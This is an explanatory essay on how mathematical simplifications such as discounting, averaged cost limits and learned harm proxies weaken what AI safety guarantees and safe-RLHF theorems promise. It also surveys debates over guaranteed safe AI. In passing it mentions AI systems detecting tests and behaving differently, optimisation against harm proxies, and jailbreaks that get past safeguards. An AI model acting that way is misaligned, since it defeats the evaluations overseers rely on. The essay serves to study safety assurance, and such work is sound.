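# How Mathematical Simplifications Change What an AI Safety Guarantee Promises

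## What a safety guarantee promises and why its mathematics is simplified

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proved statement that the system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Some ordinary software already has similar guarantees. The microkernel seL4, the innermost layer of an operating system, has a formal proof of correctness, and Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it withstood attacks by red teams (people whose job is to break a system) on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Extending this to advanced AI is harder because the properties people care about concern the outside world over long periods, and nobody knows how to prove theorems about that directly. Researchers therefore prove something easier by discounting later failures, limiting an average cost, replacing harm with a quantity that a computer can train against, smoothing or loosening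 the problem, or counting only a fixed number of steps.

The wanted property is the safety property people care about, written out before any simplification, and the proved property is what the theorem establishes after it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee needs to know how much the two differ, and checking the proof for mistakes will not show that.

### The parts of a guarantee

The claim "this system is safe" is too vague to prove. A provable claim has to specify which system it covers, what counts as failure, which inputs and time period it applies to, with what probability it holds, and which model of the world it assumes.

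Most parts of a safety guarantee are easy to misread. The system might be a neural network alone, or the network together with its tools, filters and human operators, and a proof about one does not carry over to the other. A regulator who receives a proof from a vendor also needs some reason to think it applies to the system in question, which Ammann lists as an open problem. The range of inputs covered matters because people search for inputs that cause failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A guarantee over inputs that resemble the test inputs would not have covered those users. A guarantee that gives a probability must also specify what the probability refers to. A 1% failure probability might mean that one conversation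 in a hundred goes wrong, or that there is a 1% chance that training produced a system that goes wrong for everybody.

Most of the current discussion uses the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally a certificate that others can check for themselves. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the traffic scenarios, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and the specification could be a ranked rulebook.

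In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. It returns a set because a modeller often cannot assign a probability to events such as a pedestrian's next move, but can list the possibilities and require the specification to hold for all of them. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range. The six parts fit this framework fairly well. The policy is the system, the specification covers the failure and usually the duration, the number is the probability, and the world model covers the rest, including the inputs.

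Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at 9. They hold that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a formula gives how much of the state space remains unchecked after a finite run. The result at any level is relative to the world model.

### An agent that fails once in ten thousand steps

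A common world model in this literature is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a simple example, an agent is either working or failed. At each step while it works, it can wait, which is safe, or proceed, which gets something done but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of moving the agent into the failed state. Failure is irreversible, meaning that no later action by the agent or anyone else can return it to working or restore what was lost. Harm is measured by a cost, which is a number assigned to each step. The move into the failed state has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The policy being assessed always proceeds.

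The chance of surviving *n* steps is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of having failed by then is

P(n) = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If an agent has a one in ten thousand chance of failing at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of failing at least once is 1% after 100 steps, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and above 99.99% after 100,000. A manager told "one in ten thousand" would probably make a different decision about the agent than one told "63%", though both figures are right. Keeping the chance of failure over 10,000 steps to 1% would require a chance per step of about one in a million.

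The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues take a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps, in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Confidence that the policy meets the specification in the real world should then be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000, a flawless proof supports a figure of only 37%. (The true figure could be higher, since a wrong model need not mean a harmful outcome.)

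### What the simplifications buy

Given numbers like these, it may seem odd that anyone would settle for proving an easier property. The reasons are mostly good ones.

Discounting makes both the total cost and the planning algorithm's estimates converge. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost by γ for each step of delay, so a cost *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Without discounting, the costs of an endless run can add up to infinity, which makes totals useless for comparison. With discounting, if no step costs more than 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The standard planning algorithm, value iteration, re-estimates the cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it, and discounting reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size on every sweep. A thousand sweeps at γ = 0.99 cut the error more than 20,000-fold.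 The agent above then has an expected discounted cost of about 0.0099, even though it is certain to fail eventually if it keeps proceeding.

Training adjusts a network's parameters by following the slope, or gradient, of a loss function. Whether harm occurred is a yes-or-no fact, so a function that records it is flat almost everywhere, with a jump where the answer changes, and its slope gives the training algorithm no direction. Surrogates and smoothing both provide a usable slope. A surrogate is an easier quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as a harm score that rises gradually as an output gets worse. Smoothing keeps the original function but averages it over small disturbances, which turns the jump into a ramp.

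Averages and relaxations help by making problems convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall, so a solver cannot get stuck at a worse one. Expected cost in a finite Markov decision process is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Finding the best policy under a limit on expected cost is therefore a linear programme, a kind of convex problem that computers solve routinely. Verifying a neural network is not a convex problem, because each unit's response has a bend. A relaxation encloses each bend in a slightly larger convex region. Solving the problem over these regions quickly gives a bound on the worst case, but rarely the exact worst case.

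No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever reach a forbidden state. If a guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps, called its horizon, and each step has finitely many possible inputs, a finite search can settle the question, though the search may be enormous. The most ambitious proposal for AI safety guarantees, by Dalrymple and colleagues, also depends on simplifications. They recommend something close to a fixed horizon, in which a system is deployed for a limited period and then shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also acknowledge that a coarser description of the world can make verification easier at some loss of accuracy.

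Guarantees about learning are harder to obtain. An observer who sees no failures needs about 30,000 steps to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per step is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that has to learn for itself which actions are dangerous needs to see failures, or something like them, but in this example the first failure ends the run. Theorems about learning therefore tend to assume that the learner can return to where it was, or that it can learn from a frequent, harmless signal in place of the rare, harmful one. They then bound regret, which is the learner's total shortfall against a reference policy over a run.

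### Setting the wanted and proved properties side by side

Suppose an operator wants to run the agent for 10,000 steps with at most a 1% chance of irreversible failure, and a supplier offers a theorem about single steps. An assessor can write out the operator's requirement and the supplier's theorem part by part.

| Part | Wanted property | Proved property |
|---|---|---|
| System | the agent as deployed, with its tools | the policy "always proceed" |
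| Failure | any loss that no later action restores | entry into the failed state |
| Inputs | whatever arrives | only what the two-state model contains |
| Duration | 10,000 steps | one step |
| Probability | at most 1% | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Model | the real world | a Markov decision process |

Every row differs, but the difference in duration matters most here and is the easiest to quantify. An agent can satisfy the proved property exactly and still have a 63% chance of failing over the period the operator has in mind.

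A simplification is sound if the wanted property holds whenever the proved property does. If the supplier had proved that the chance of failure is at most one in a million per step, the assessor could add up the chances for 10,000 steps and get a total of at most 1%, whether or not the steps are independent. That single-step theorem would be enough as far as duration is concerned.

Sound simplifications usually produce some false alarms. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a check that a virus cannot infect humans. It compares every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejects the virus if any pair could let it in. The check needs no simulation of a human body, but it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A sound simplification taken too far makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. For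 example, adding up chances of 1 in 10,000 over 20,000 steps gives an upper bound of 2 on the total probability, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

Other simplifications are exact only in a limit. Discounted cost approaches total cost as γ approaches 1, and some verifiers give an estimate that would be correct if they ran forever. Ammann's reply concedes that nobody can trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the search may have missed whole regions that contain failures. To rely on a limit theorem, an assessor needs an error bound for the γ or amount of computing actually used, because the theorem alone doesn't show how large the error is at that setting.

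Some simplifications are neither sound nor exact in any limit. The usual example is a learned proxy for harm. It may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it may reliably diverge from that judgement once a capable system optimises against it. A theorem about the proxy therefore needs separate, usually empirical evidence connecting the proxy to harm.

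An unsound simplification matters most when failures are rare, late or irreversible. Averages and samples can miss rare failures: a thousand trial steps of the example agent show no failure with probability 90%. A fixed horizon can leave out late failures, and discounting gives them little weight, yet half of this agent's runs first fail after step 6,900. Averages also mislead when failures are irreversible, because good steps afterwards cannot make up for the bad one. If the agent could recover within a step, it would spend about 0.01% of its time in the failed state, which an operator might reasonably accept. Because it cannot recover, it spends on average 37% of a 10,000-step run there. An unsound proof about a chatbot's spelling does little harm, because spelling mistakes turn up in testing and can be fixed.

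### Whether such guarantees are worth seeking

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. Relying on a test result means assuming that deployment will resemble the test. That assumption fails if a system detects the test and behaves differently, and it weakens over a long deployment as the world changes. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

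Andrew Dickson, the critic whom Ammann's reply quotes most, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and probably only over short periods. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the lander would land, or even that a short circuit would not crash the software. On this view, engineers can only estimate how physical systems will behave, and calling those estimates guarantees misleads people.

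Dickson's objection rests partly on misreading the proposal's advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out in a comment on Dickson's essay that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. Ammann adds in a reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature is below 50 degrees. This can be true without anyone knowing the temperature, and a proof can build on it. But a proof inside the model cannot establish that the real temperature stays below 50, so someone still has to establish that separately.

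The better reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann both give, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model puts them where people can inspect them. This seems right, and it is more modest than the word "guarantee" suggests. Someone who doubts the 63% figure for the running agent has exactly one number to measure, whereas it is hard to know where to begin checking a general impression that the agent is safe. An explicit assumption can still be false, but the proof lists what has to be true, and so shows where more work, or a monitor during deployment, would help.

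Short horizons are a separate point of disagreement. Ammann's reply describes an architecture in which an advanced controller runs only while a cautious backup could still take over, so the verifier has to check just a couple of steps ahead. This works where danger builds up gradually. It would not help with the running agent, which fails without warning from an ordinary working state. A guarantee that covers a single action, such as the published Bayesian bound on harm, raises a similar question about what happens over many actions.

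A much harsher commenter on the reply, apparently the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, called it risible to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, and described the whole agenda as vaporware. He also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when asked about feasibility but near-future AI in general when asked about importance. That complaint is at least partly right. Ammann grants that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, and recommends it for things like electrical grids and supply chains. Another commenter answered that "vaporware" was unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

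The largest public programme behind the idea has changed course since then. ARIA, the British public research agency that funds much of this work, dropped its plan to train specialised AI for the purpose. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. It chose instead to extend its mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to other uses, including verifying software and hardware. By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, judged timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI less likely, and had made cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22m, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Ammann also expects that as proofs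 become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. If so, assessors will spend a larger share of their time comparing the properties people wanted with the properties that were proved, since AI can take over much of the proving but people still have to decide what is worth proving.

A further criticism comes from safety engineering. AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A mathematical guarantee would normally inform a decision as one piece of evidence in such a case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that the safety cases now circulating for frontier AI use the name but omit much of the method. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power build the case from the start of development to decommissioning.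 AI developers mostly make theirs at the point of deployment, and argue that a system is safe because they have looked for problems and found none. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument.

They also put hazard identification first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly observes, from its own comparison with the engineering literature, that common practice is to list hazards and the paths to them, then divide the argument accordingly. For mathematical guarantees, this means writing down the wanted property before looking at the theorem. An analyst who does so will notice that the theorem covers only the first of the 10,000 steps, which an analyst who starts from the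 theorem may well miss.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose networks, since there have long been concerns that these methods are impractical even for much more modest software. Ammann largely agrees that the weights of such networks are intractable to reason about, but replies that the proposal does not require it, because the verifier checks the system's proposed actions against the world model and the network can remain a black box. This answers the objection about networks but not the one about timing, because a certificate issued at deployment covers the system, the inputs and the world as the model represented them that day.

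## Limiting expected cost instead of every outcome

A limit on harm can apply to the average over many runs, to every run, or to every step of every run. An assessor should first find out which of these a theorem uses, because a limit on the average still allows individual runs with unacceptable harm.

### The main forms of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of safety constraint. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from rewards and costs. Most guarantees use one of the four forms below, where C is the total cost of a run, c is the cost of a single step, and E is an average over runs.

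| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| Probability of any violation | P(at least one step is unsafe) ≤ p |
| Cumulative cost with probability one | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| Limit at every state | P(c ≤ b) = 1 at every step |

The other three are variants: a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, a limit on the expected cost of each step, and a per-step limit that changes over time.

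If the total cost of every run is at most d, the average is too, so a cumulative limit that holds with probability one implies the same limit on expected cost. A limit on expected cost, however, does not guarantee that every run stays within it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times that limit.

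If costs are never negative, a limit *d* on expected cost also limits how often bad runs can occur. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs that cost *k* or more is at most *d*/*k*. With a budget of 25, up to a quarter of runs can cost 100 or more, which is probably not the guarantee a buyer expected.

An average can also bound the probability of any violation. The survey by Wachi and colleagues gives the inequality

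P(at least one step is unsafe) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

which holds because every run with a violation adds at least one to the count. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps, without discounting, therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of any violation. This is a sound simplification, but it can be much too strict. For the agent that always proceeds, the expected count over 10,000 steps is about 3,700, which is vacuous as a bound on its 63% chance of failure. Charging only for the move into the failed state removes the excess. An irreversible failure happens at most once per run, so the expected cost then equals the probability of failure exactly.

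A cumulative cost limit that holds with probability one is equivalent to a per-step limit equal to the remaining budget, which shrinks during the run. A fixed per-step limit of b is weaker over long runs because it only caps the total at b times the number of steps.

All these relations require non-negative costs, except the step from a limit on every run to a limit on the average. The survey assumes costs between 0 and 1 and notes that its analysis depends on their sign. If costs can be negative, negative costs from harmless behaviour can offset the positive costs of harm.

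### From every response to the average response

Language models are often trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches them to produce responses that score well on a learned measure of people's preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm by training a reward model R on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on judgements of harm. Annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and training pushes the cost above 0 for harmful responses and below 0 for harmless ones.

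Their stated aim is strict:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

Dai and colleagues then write that ensuring safety for all potential responses "is not straightforward using RL methods", and they train on a different problem:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a setting, and a higher d requires a lower average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits the average cost for much the same reason, because the strict version would require a neural network to keep the cost of every possible response below 0. The strict version may even be impossible to satisfy, since a language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every string some probability, and a single harmful string breaks the constraint.

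The averaged constraint is easy to satisfy with harmful responses still present. Take ten prompts, set d to 0, and suppose that nine responses cost −1 and one costs +9. The costs sum to zero, so the model passes, though one response in ten is seriously harmful. More generally, if harmless responses cost −S and harmful ones cost +H, the model passes as long as the harmful share is at most

(S − d) / (S + H)

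With S = 1, H = 9 and d = 0, this gives 10%. If training then makes the harmless responses blander, so that they cost −2, the permitted share of harmful responses rises to 18%, even though the harmful responses are just as harmful as before. Raising d to 1 lowers it to 9%. Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly, because the permitted share also depends on the costs assigned to the harmless responses.

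### Removing the credit for harmless responses

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They call a model *expected safe* if its average cost is at most 0, and *critically safe* if no response to any prompt in the data costs more than 0. Every critically safe model is also expected safe, but the model in their example, which has costs of −10 on one prompt and +5 on another, is only expected safe.

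Their remedy replaces C with max(C, 0), which keeps harmful costs unchanged and sets harmless ones to zero. In the ten-prompt example, the average rises from 0 to 0.9. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if harmful responses have probability zero. An average can therefore enforce a limit on every response if the cost is never negative and the limit is exactly zero. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalised problem is equivalent to the strict one when the weight on the penalty can grow without bound.

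The tests used two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, with training prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. In the table's fourth column, a response counts as safe if its learned cost is at most 0.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
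| Llama3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show that a model can meet the limit on average cost and still produce unsafe responses. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost is 12.5 points inside the limit, but 9% of responses are unsafe according to the same cost model. On Llama3.2-3B, 23% are unsafe. GPT-4 found many more unsafe responses, but it judged a largely different set of prompts, so the gap between the last two columns reflects both the change of judge and the change of prompts. Both judges rank the methods in the same order. The stricter training did not reduce helpfulness here either. It raised the average reward on Alpaca-7B by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

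In another experiment, Peng and colleagues began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the constraint on average cost did not make the model safer, which is unsurprising because it already met that constraint. Training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses.

None of these models is critically safe. The rectified versions still gave unsafe responses 4% and 9% of the time. In practice, Peng and colleagues cap the penalty weight and estimate the training signal from batches of prompts, so the equivalence theorem does not cover the models they trained. The measured rates are the strongest evidence an assessor has about the safety of those models.

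### High confidence about an average

Nobody observes a model's true average cost. It has to come from a sample, and a low estimate may be luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with that uncertainty. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then measures the trained model's costs on the held-out prompts. From *m* costs with mean Z and standard deviation σ, it calculates an upper bound

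U = Z + t σ / √*m*

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. If U is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost of whatever the procedure returns is within the limit. This probability is over the whole procedure, from drawing the data to the final test, so δ does not limit the share of responses that are harmful.

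If harmful responses in the ten-prompt example cost +8 instead, the average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.7. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin t σ / √*m* is about 0.055. If the sample mean is close to the true average, the upper bound is about −0.045 and the model passes, even though one response in ten is harmful. More held-out data would make the model more likely to pass.

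The experiments support the theorem's actual claim. Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times at δ = 0.1, and no returned model's average cost exceeded the limit. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would get through 30 runs without a failure in only about 4% of such experiments. They also tried five progressively stricter limits, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The theorem assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. Without that assumption, it requires costs with known bounds and a different inequality. It also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rephrase requests to evade detection can undermine this assumption.

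A simple fix is to assign a cost of 1 to every harmful response and 0 to every harmless one. The average cost is then the share of responses that are harmful, which is the quantity people care about, and a held-out test can bound it. If a test of 4,000 responses found no harmful ones, an exact binomial calculation would show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.075%. That bound still allows a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

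### What "certifiable" covers

The title *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) suggests a guarantee for each response, but the paper states that its objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)". Pandit and colleagues also use a rectified penalty, but they average the costs first and penalise only the amount by which the average exceeds its limit, whereas Peng and colleagues apply the maximum to each response and then average. In the original ten-prompt example, with costs of −1 and +9 and a limit of 0, averaging first gives a penalty of zero.

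Their theorem shows that the best possible policy under this objective has an average cost at most ε above the limit d if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. If rewards can be negative, which the theorem's wording allows, the excess can be as large as 2ε. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight and do not use R_max, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for the model they trained.

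Their cost model is a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, so a harmless response cannot offset a harmful one with a negative cost. By Markov's inequality, an average score of at most 0.05 would mean that at most 10% of responses score 0.5 or higher. The same inference doesn't hold for Safe RLHF, because its costs can be negative.

On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around a model's safeguards, Pandit and colleagues' method gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98, as scored by their own cost model. That is a large improvement, but 12% of the attacks still worked. Pandit and colleagues defend limiting the expected cost by arguing that a limit on every response would make training focus on the single worst violation, which they expect to be brittle. The concern is plausible. But they also criticise Safe RLHF for lacking per-instance guarantees, which they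 call essential against jailbreaks, and their own theorem doesn't provide those guarantees either. An attacker chooses the prompt, so a limit on the average cost over ordinary prompts gives little protection.

### Tracking what remains of the budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for a cumulative limit that holds with probability one. They give the example of landing a plane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. Their method adds the remaining safety budget, z, to the state that the policy observes. The budget starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it:

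z(next) = z(now) − c

If z falls below zero, the cost of the task becomes infinite. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore makes the expected cost infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost must stay within budget with probability one. Observing z also lets the policy act more cautiously as the budget runs down, which a policy that observes only the original state cannot do.

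Computers cannot train against an infinite cost, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a finite penalty, *n*. This brings back a trade-off, because a policy with a small chance of going over budget can still score best if it earns enough task reward. They prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as *n* grows, but they give no error bound for a particular *n*. In their tests, raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back, which they attribute to numerical problems. All the evaluated runs stayed within budget on a simulated pendulum, but a few went over on the harder Safety Gym tasks, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards. The method also allows runs to go over budget during training.

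A double-pendulum experiment shows that safe runs can offset unsafe ones in the average even without randomness in the environment. Methods with an expected-cost limit produced policies that prioritised the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost met the limit, but some starting positions reliably led to unsafe runs.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the remaining-budget idea to language models. Its method tracks the budget while the model generates a response and steers generation without retraining.

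Keeping cost within a limit at every step, even during training, requires stronger assumptions. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) argue that safety on average is not enough for a Mars rover, because a single violation may be catastrophic. They assume that some good policy stays clear of the limit by a fixed margin, that the learner has a reliable bound on its own errors about cost, and that an emergency stop can return it to the start from any state. Their guarantee still holds only with high probability. An emergency stop would not help the agent that always proceeds, because that agent fails without warning. If the limit on failure had to hold with probability one, the agent would be allowed only to wait.

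### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which makes it a compromise between the average and the worst case. In Tetteh and Fleming's example of 100 runs, the policy's average cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst tenth of runs is 100, which is over budget. If the CVaR is within budget, the overall average is too. Some outcomes may still exceed the budget, but at most a fraction α of them.

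CVaR adds information when failures differ in size. If every failure costs 1 and failures are rarer than α, CVaR is the average cost divided by α, so limiting it is equivalent to setting a stricter limit on the average.

Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR, here the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, for five standard expected-cost algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. It ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm averaged 19 on one task, within the budget, but 139 over its worst tenth of runs. The other policies exceeded the budget even on average, so the choice of constraint explains only part of the excess. Tightening the constraint, even with a version of the remaining-budget method, made the robots largely ineffective before it brought their worst runs within budget. On simulated walking and running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth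 within budget and still performed well, but some tasks may have no useful policy that meets a CVaR limit.

For language models, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of CVaR that averages over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and can give the worst cases more weight. With CVaR weighting, the learned cost model classified 97% of a small model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, the advantage nearly disappeared: the CVaR-weighted model won 29% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. The method's constraint also counts only the parts of the distribution where the new model is better than the reference,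 so a model could satisfy it by improving its moderately bad responses while its worst ones deteriorate. The guarantee on CVaR holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse.

### When an average is enough

Limiting an expected cost has practical advantages because a sample gives an unbiased estimate of that cost and can be used to work out how to adjust the policy during training. No finite sample can show that a limit holds with probability one. The survey by Wachi and colleagues reports that problems that limit the probability of any violation are hard to solve directly, so most work approximates them or adds assumptions. It also finds that probability-one limits usually reduce performance.

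An expected-cost limit is usually adequate when harms are small, frequent and repairable. Suppose one delivery robot does 10 units of damage on every run, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing a million units on each run and otherwise does none. Both average 10 units per run and meet a limit of 25. Over 1,000 runs, the first robot does 10,000 units of damage, which its owner can plan for. The second has a 99% chance of doing no damage, but otherwise does at least a million units. The average is still a sensible guide if the damage is financial and the owner is a large insurer, but not if the damage is irreversible.

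Limiting the average cost is fine in principle if a disaster has a large enough cost, but the theorems rarely assign costs that way. When the cost is capped at 1 per step, a disaster can end up counting no more than a scratch. A cost model learned from comparisons mostly reflects how confidently people judge one response to be worse than another, not how much harm it would do.

For a single irreversible failure, the safest way to limit expected cost is to give the failure a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, then set the limit at the probability of failure the operator will tolerate. For the operator who accepts a 1% chance over 10,000 steps, the limit on undiscounted expected cost is 0.01. A theorem with a budget of 25 would not help that operator, because even an agent that is certain to fail has an expected cost of only 1.

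## Discounting the cost of later failures

A cost limit of 0.01 protects the agent's operator only if it applies to undiscounted cost. Many theorems limit discounted cost instead. At γ = 0.99, the agent's discounted cost is 0.0099, which meets the limit even though the agent has a 63% chance of failure.

### Why safety theorems discount

Besides keeping endless totals finite, discounting solves a problem specific to safety. In a safe state, the probability v of staying safe forever equals the average of v over the possible next states. If an agent waits forever in a safe state, its next state is always the same one, so the equation reduces to v = v. Every number solves that, so an algorithm that starts from a wrong guess will never correct it. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, note that the undiscounted equation is generally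 not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly need not shrink errors. Their discounted equation for the waiting agent is v = (1 − γ) + γv, whose only solution is the correct one, v = 1.

Discounting can also make learning easier even when it isn't needed for convergence. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a method that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and so needs no discount, but can still use one to give the learner more frequent feedback.

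Hutter (2000) pointed out this drawback in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. He wrote that exponential discounting removes the mathematical difficulty of an endless run but "is no real solution", because it introduces an effective horizon. He also considered a discount that weakens as the agent ages, so that an agent *k* steps old looks about *k* steps ahead, but he was uncomfortable with building in any such limit from the start.

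### The random stop

For a failure that can happen at most once, a discounted cost has an exact meaning as a probability. As before, the failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Number the steps from 0, and let F be the step at which the failure happens. The expected discounted cost is then

V = Σ γᵗ P(F = t)

If a run can also stop at random with probability 1 − γ after each step, regardless of what the agent does, the chance that it is still going at step *t* is γᵗ. The chance that the failure happens before the stop is then the same sum, V. Limiting V to 1% therefore limits the probability of failing before a random stop to 1%.

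At γ = 0.99 the random stop comes after 100 steps on average, which is the effective horizon. At each step the stop is about a hundred times as likely as a failure, so the agent fails before the stop in about one run in 101, a probability of 0.0099. Hardly any of these imaginary runs last long enough for the agent's real risk to show up. Half stop within 69 steps, and the chance that one reaches step 10,000 is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

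Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove this equivalence in a slightly different form. They average the probability of failing within *h* steps over all horizons *h*, weighting each horizon by (1 − γ)γʰ, and show that the average equals the discounted cost. Their main text and appendix count the steps of a run differently, but this changes the result only by a factor of γ. They call the limit δ "the tolerated failure probability", which is accurate only for a run of random length.

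Their safety theorem also uses discounted cost. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too dangerous. The theorem guarantees that the trained policy's discounted cost is at most ε above the backup's, where ε measures how far training fell short of the optimum. But a backup policy that always failed after 1,000 steps would have a discounted cost of only about 0.00004, so it would count as very safe by this measure.

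The random stop is sometimes a real feature of the deployment. If each reply in a customer-service chat has a 1% chance of being the last, regardless of what the system says, the discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is exactly the probability of failure per conversation. Discounting then loses nothing, although an operator with 10,000 conversations and a 1% limit should still expect up to 100 failures. If costs can recur, V is the expected number of violations before the stop, which can exceed 1.

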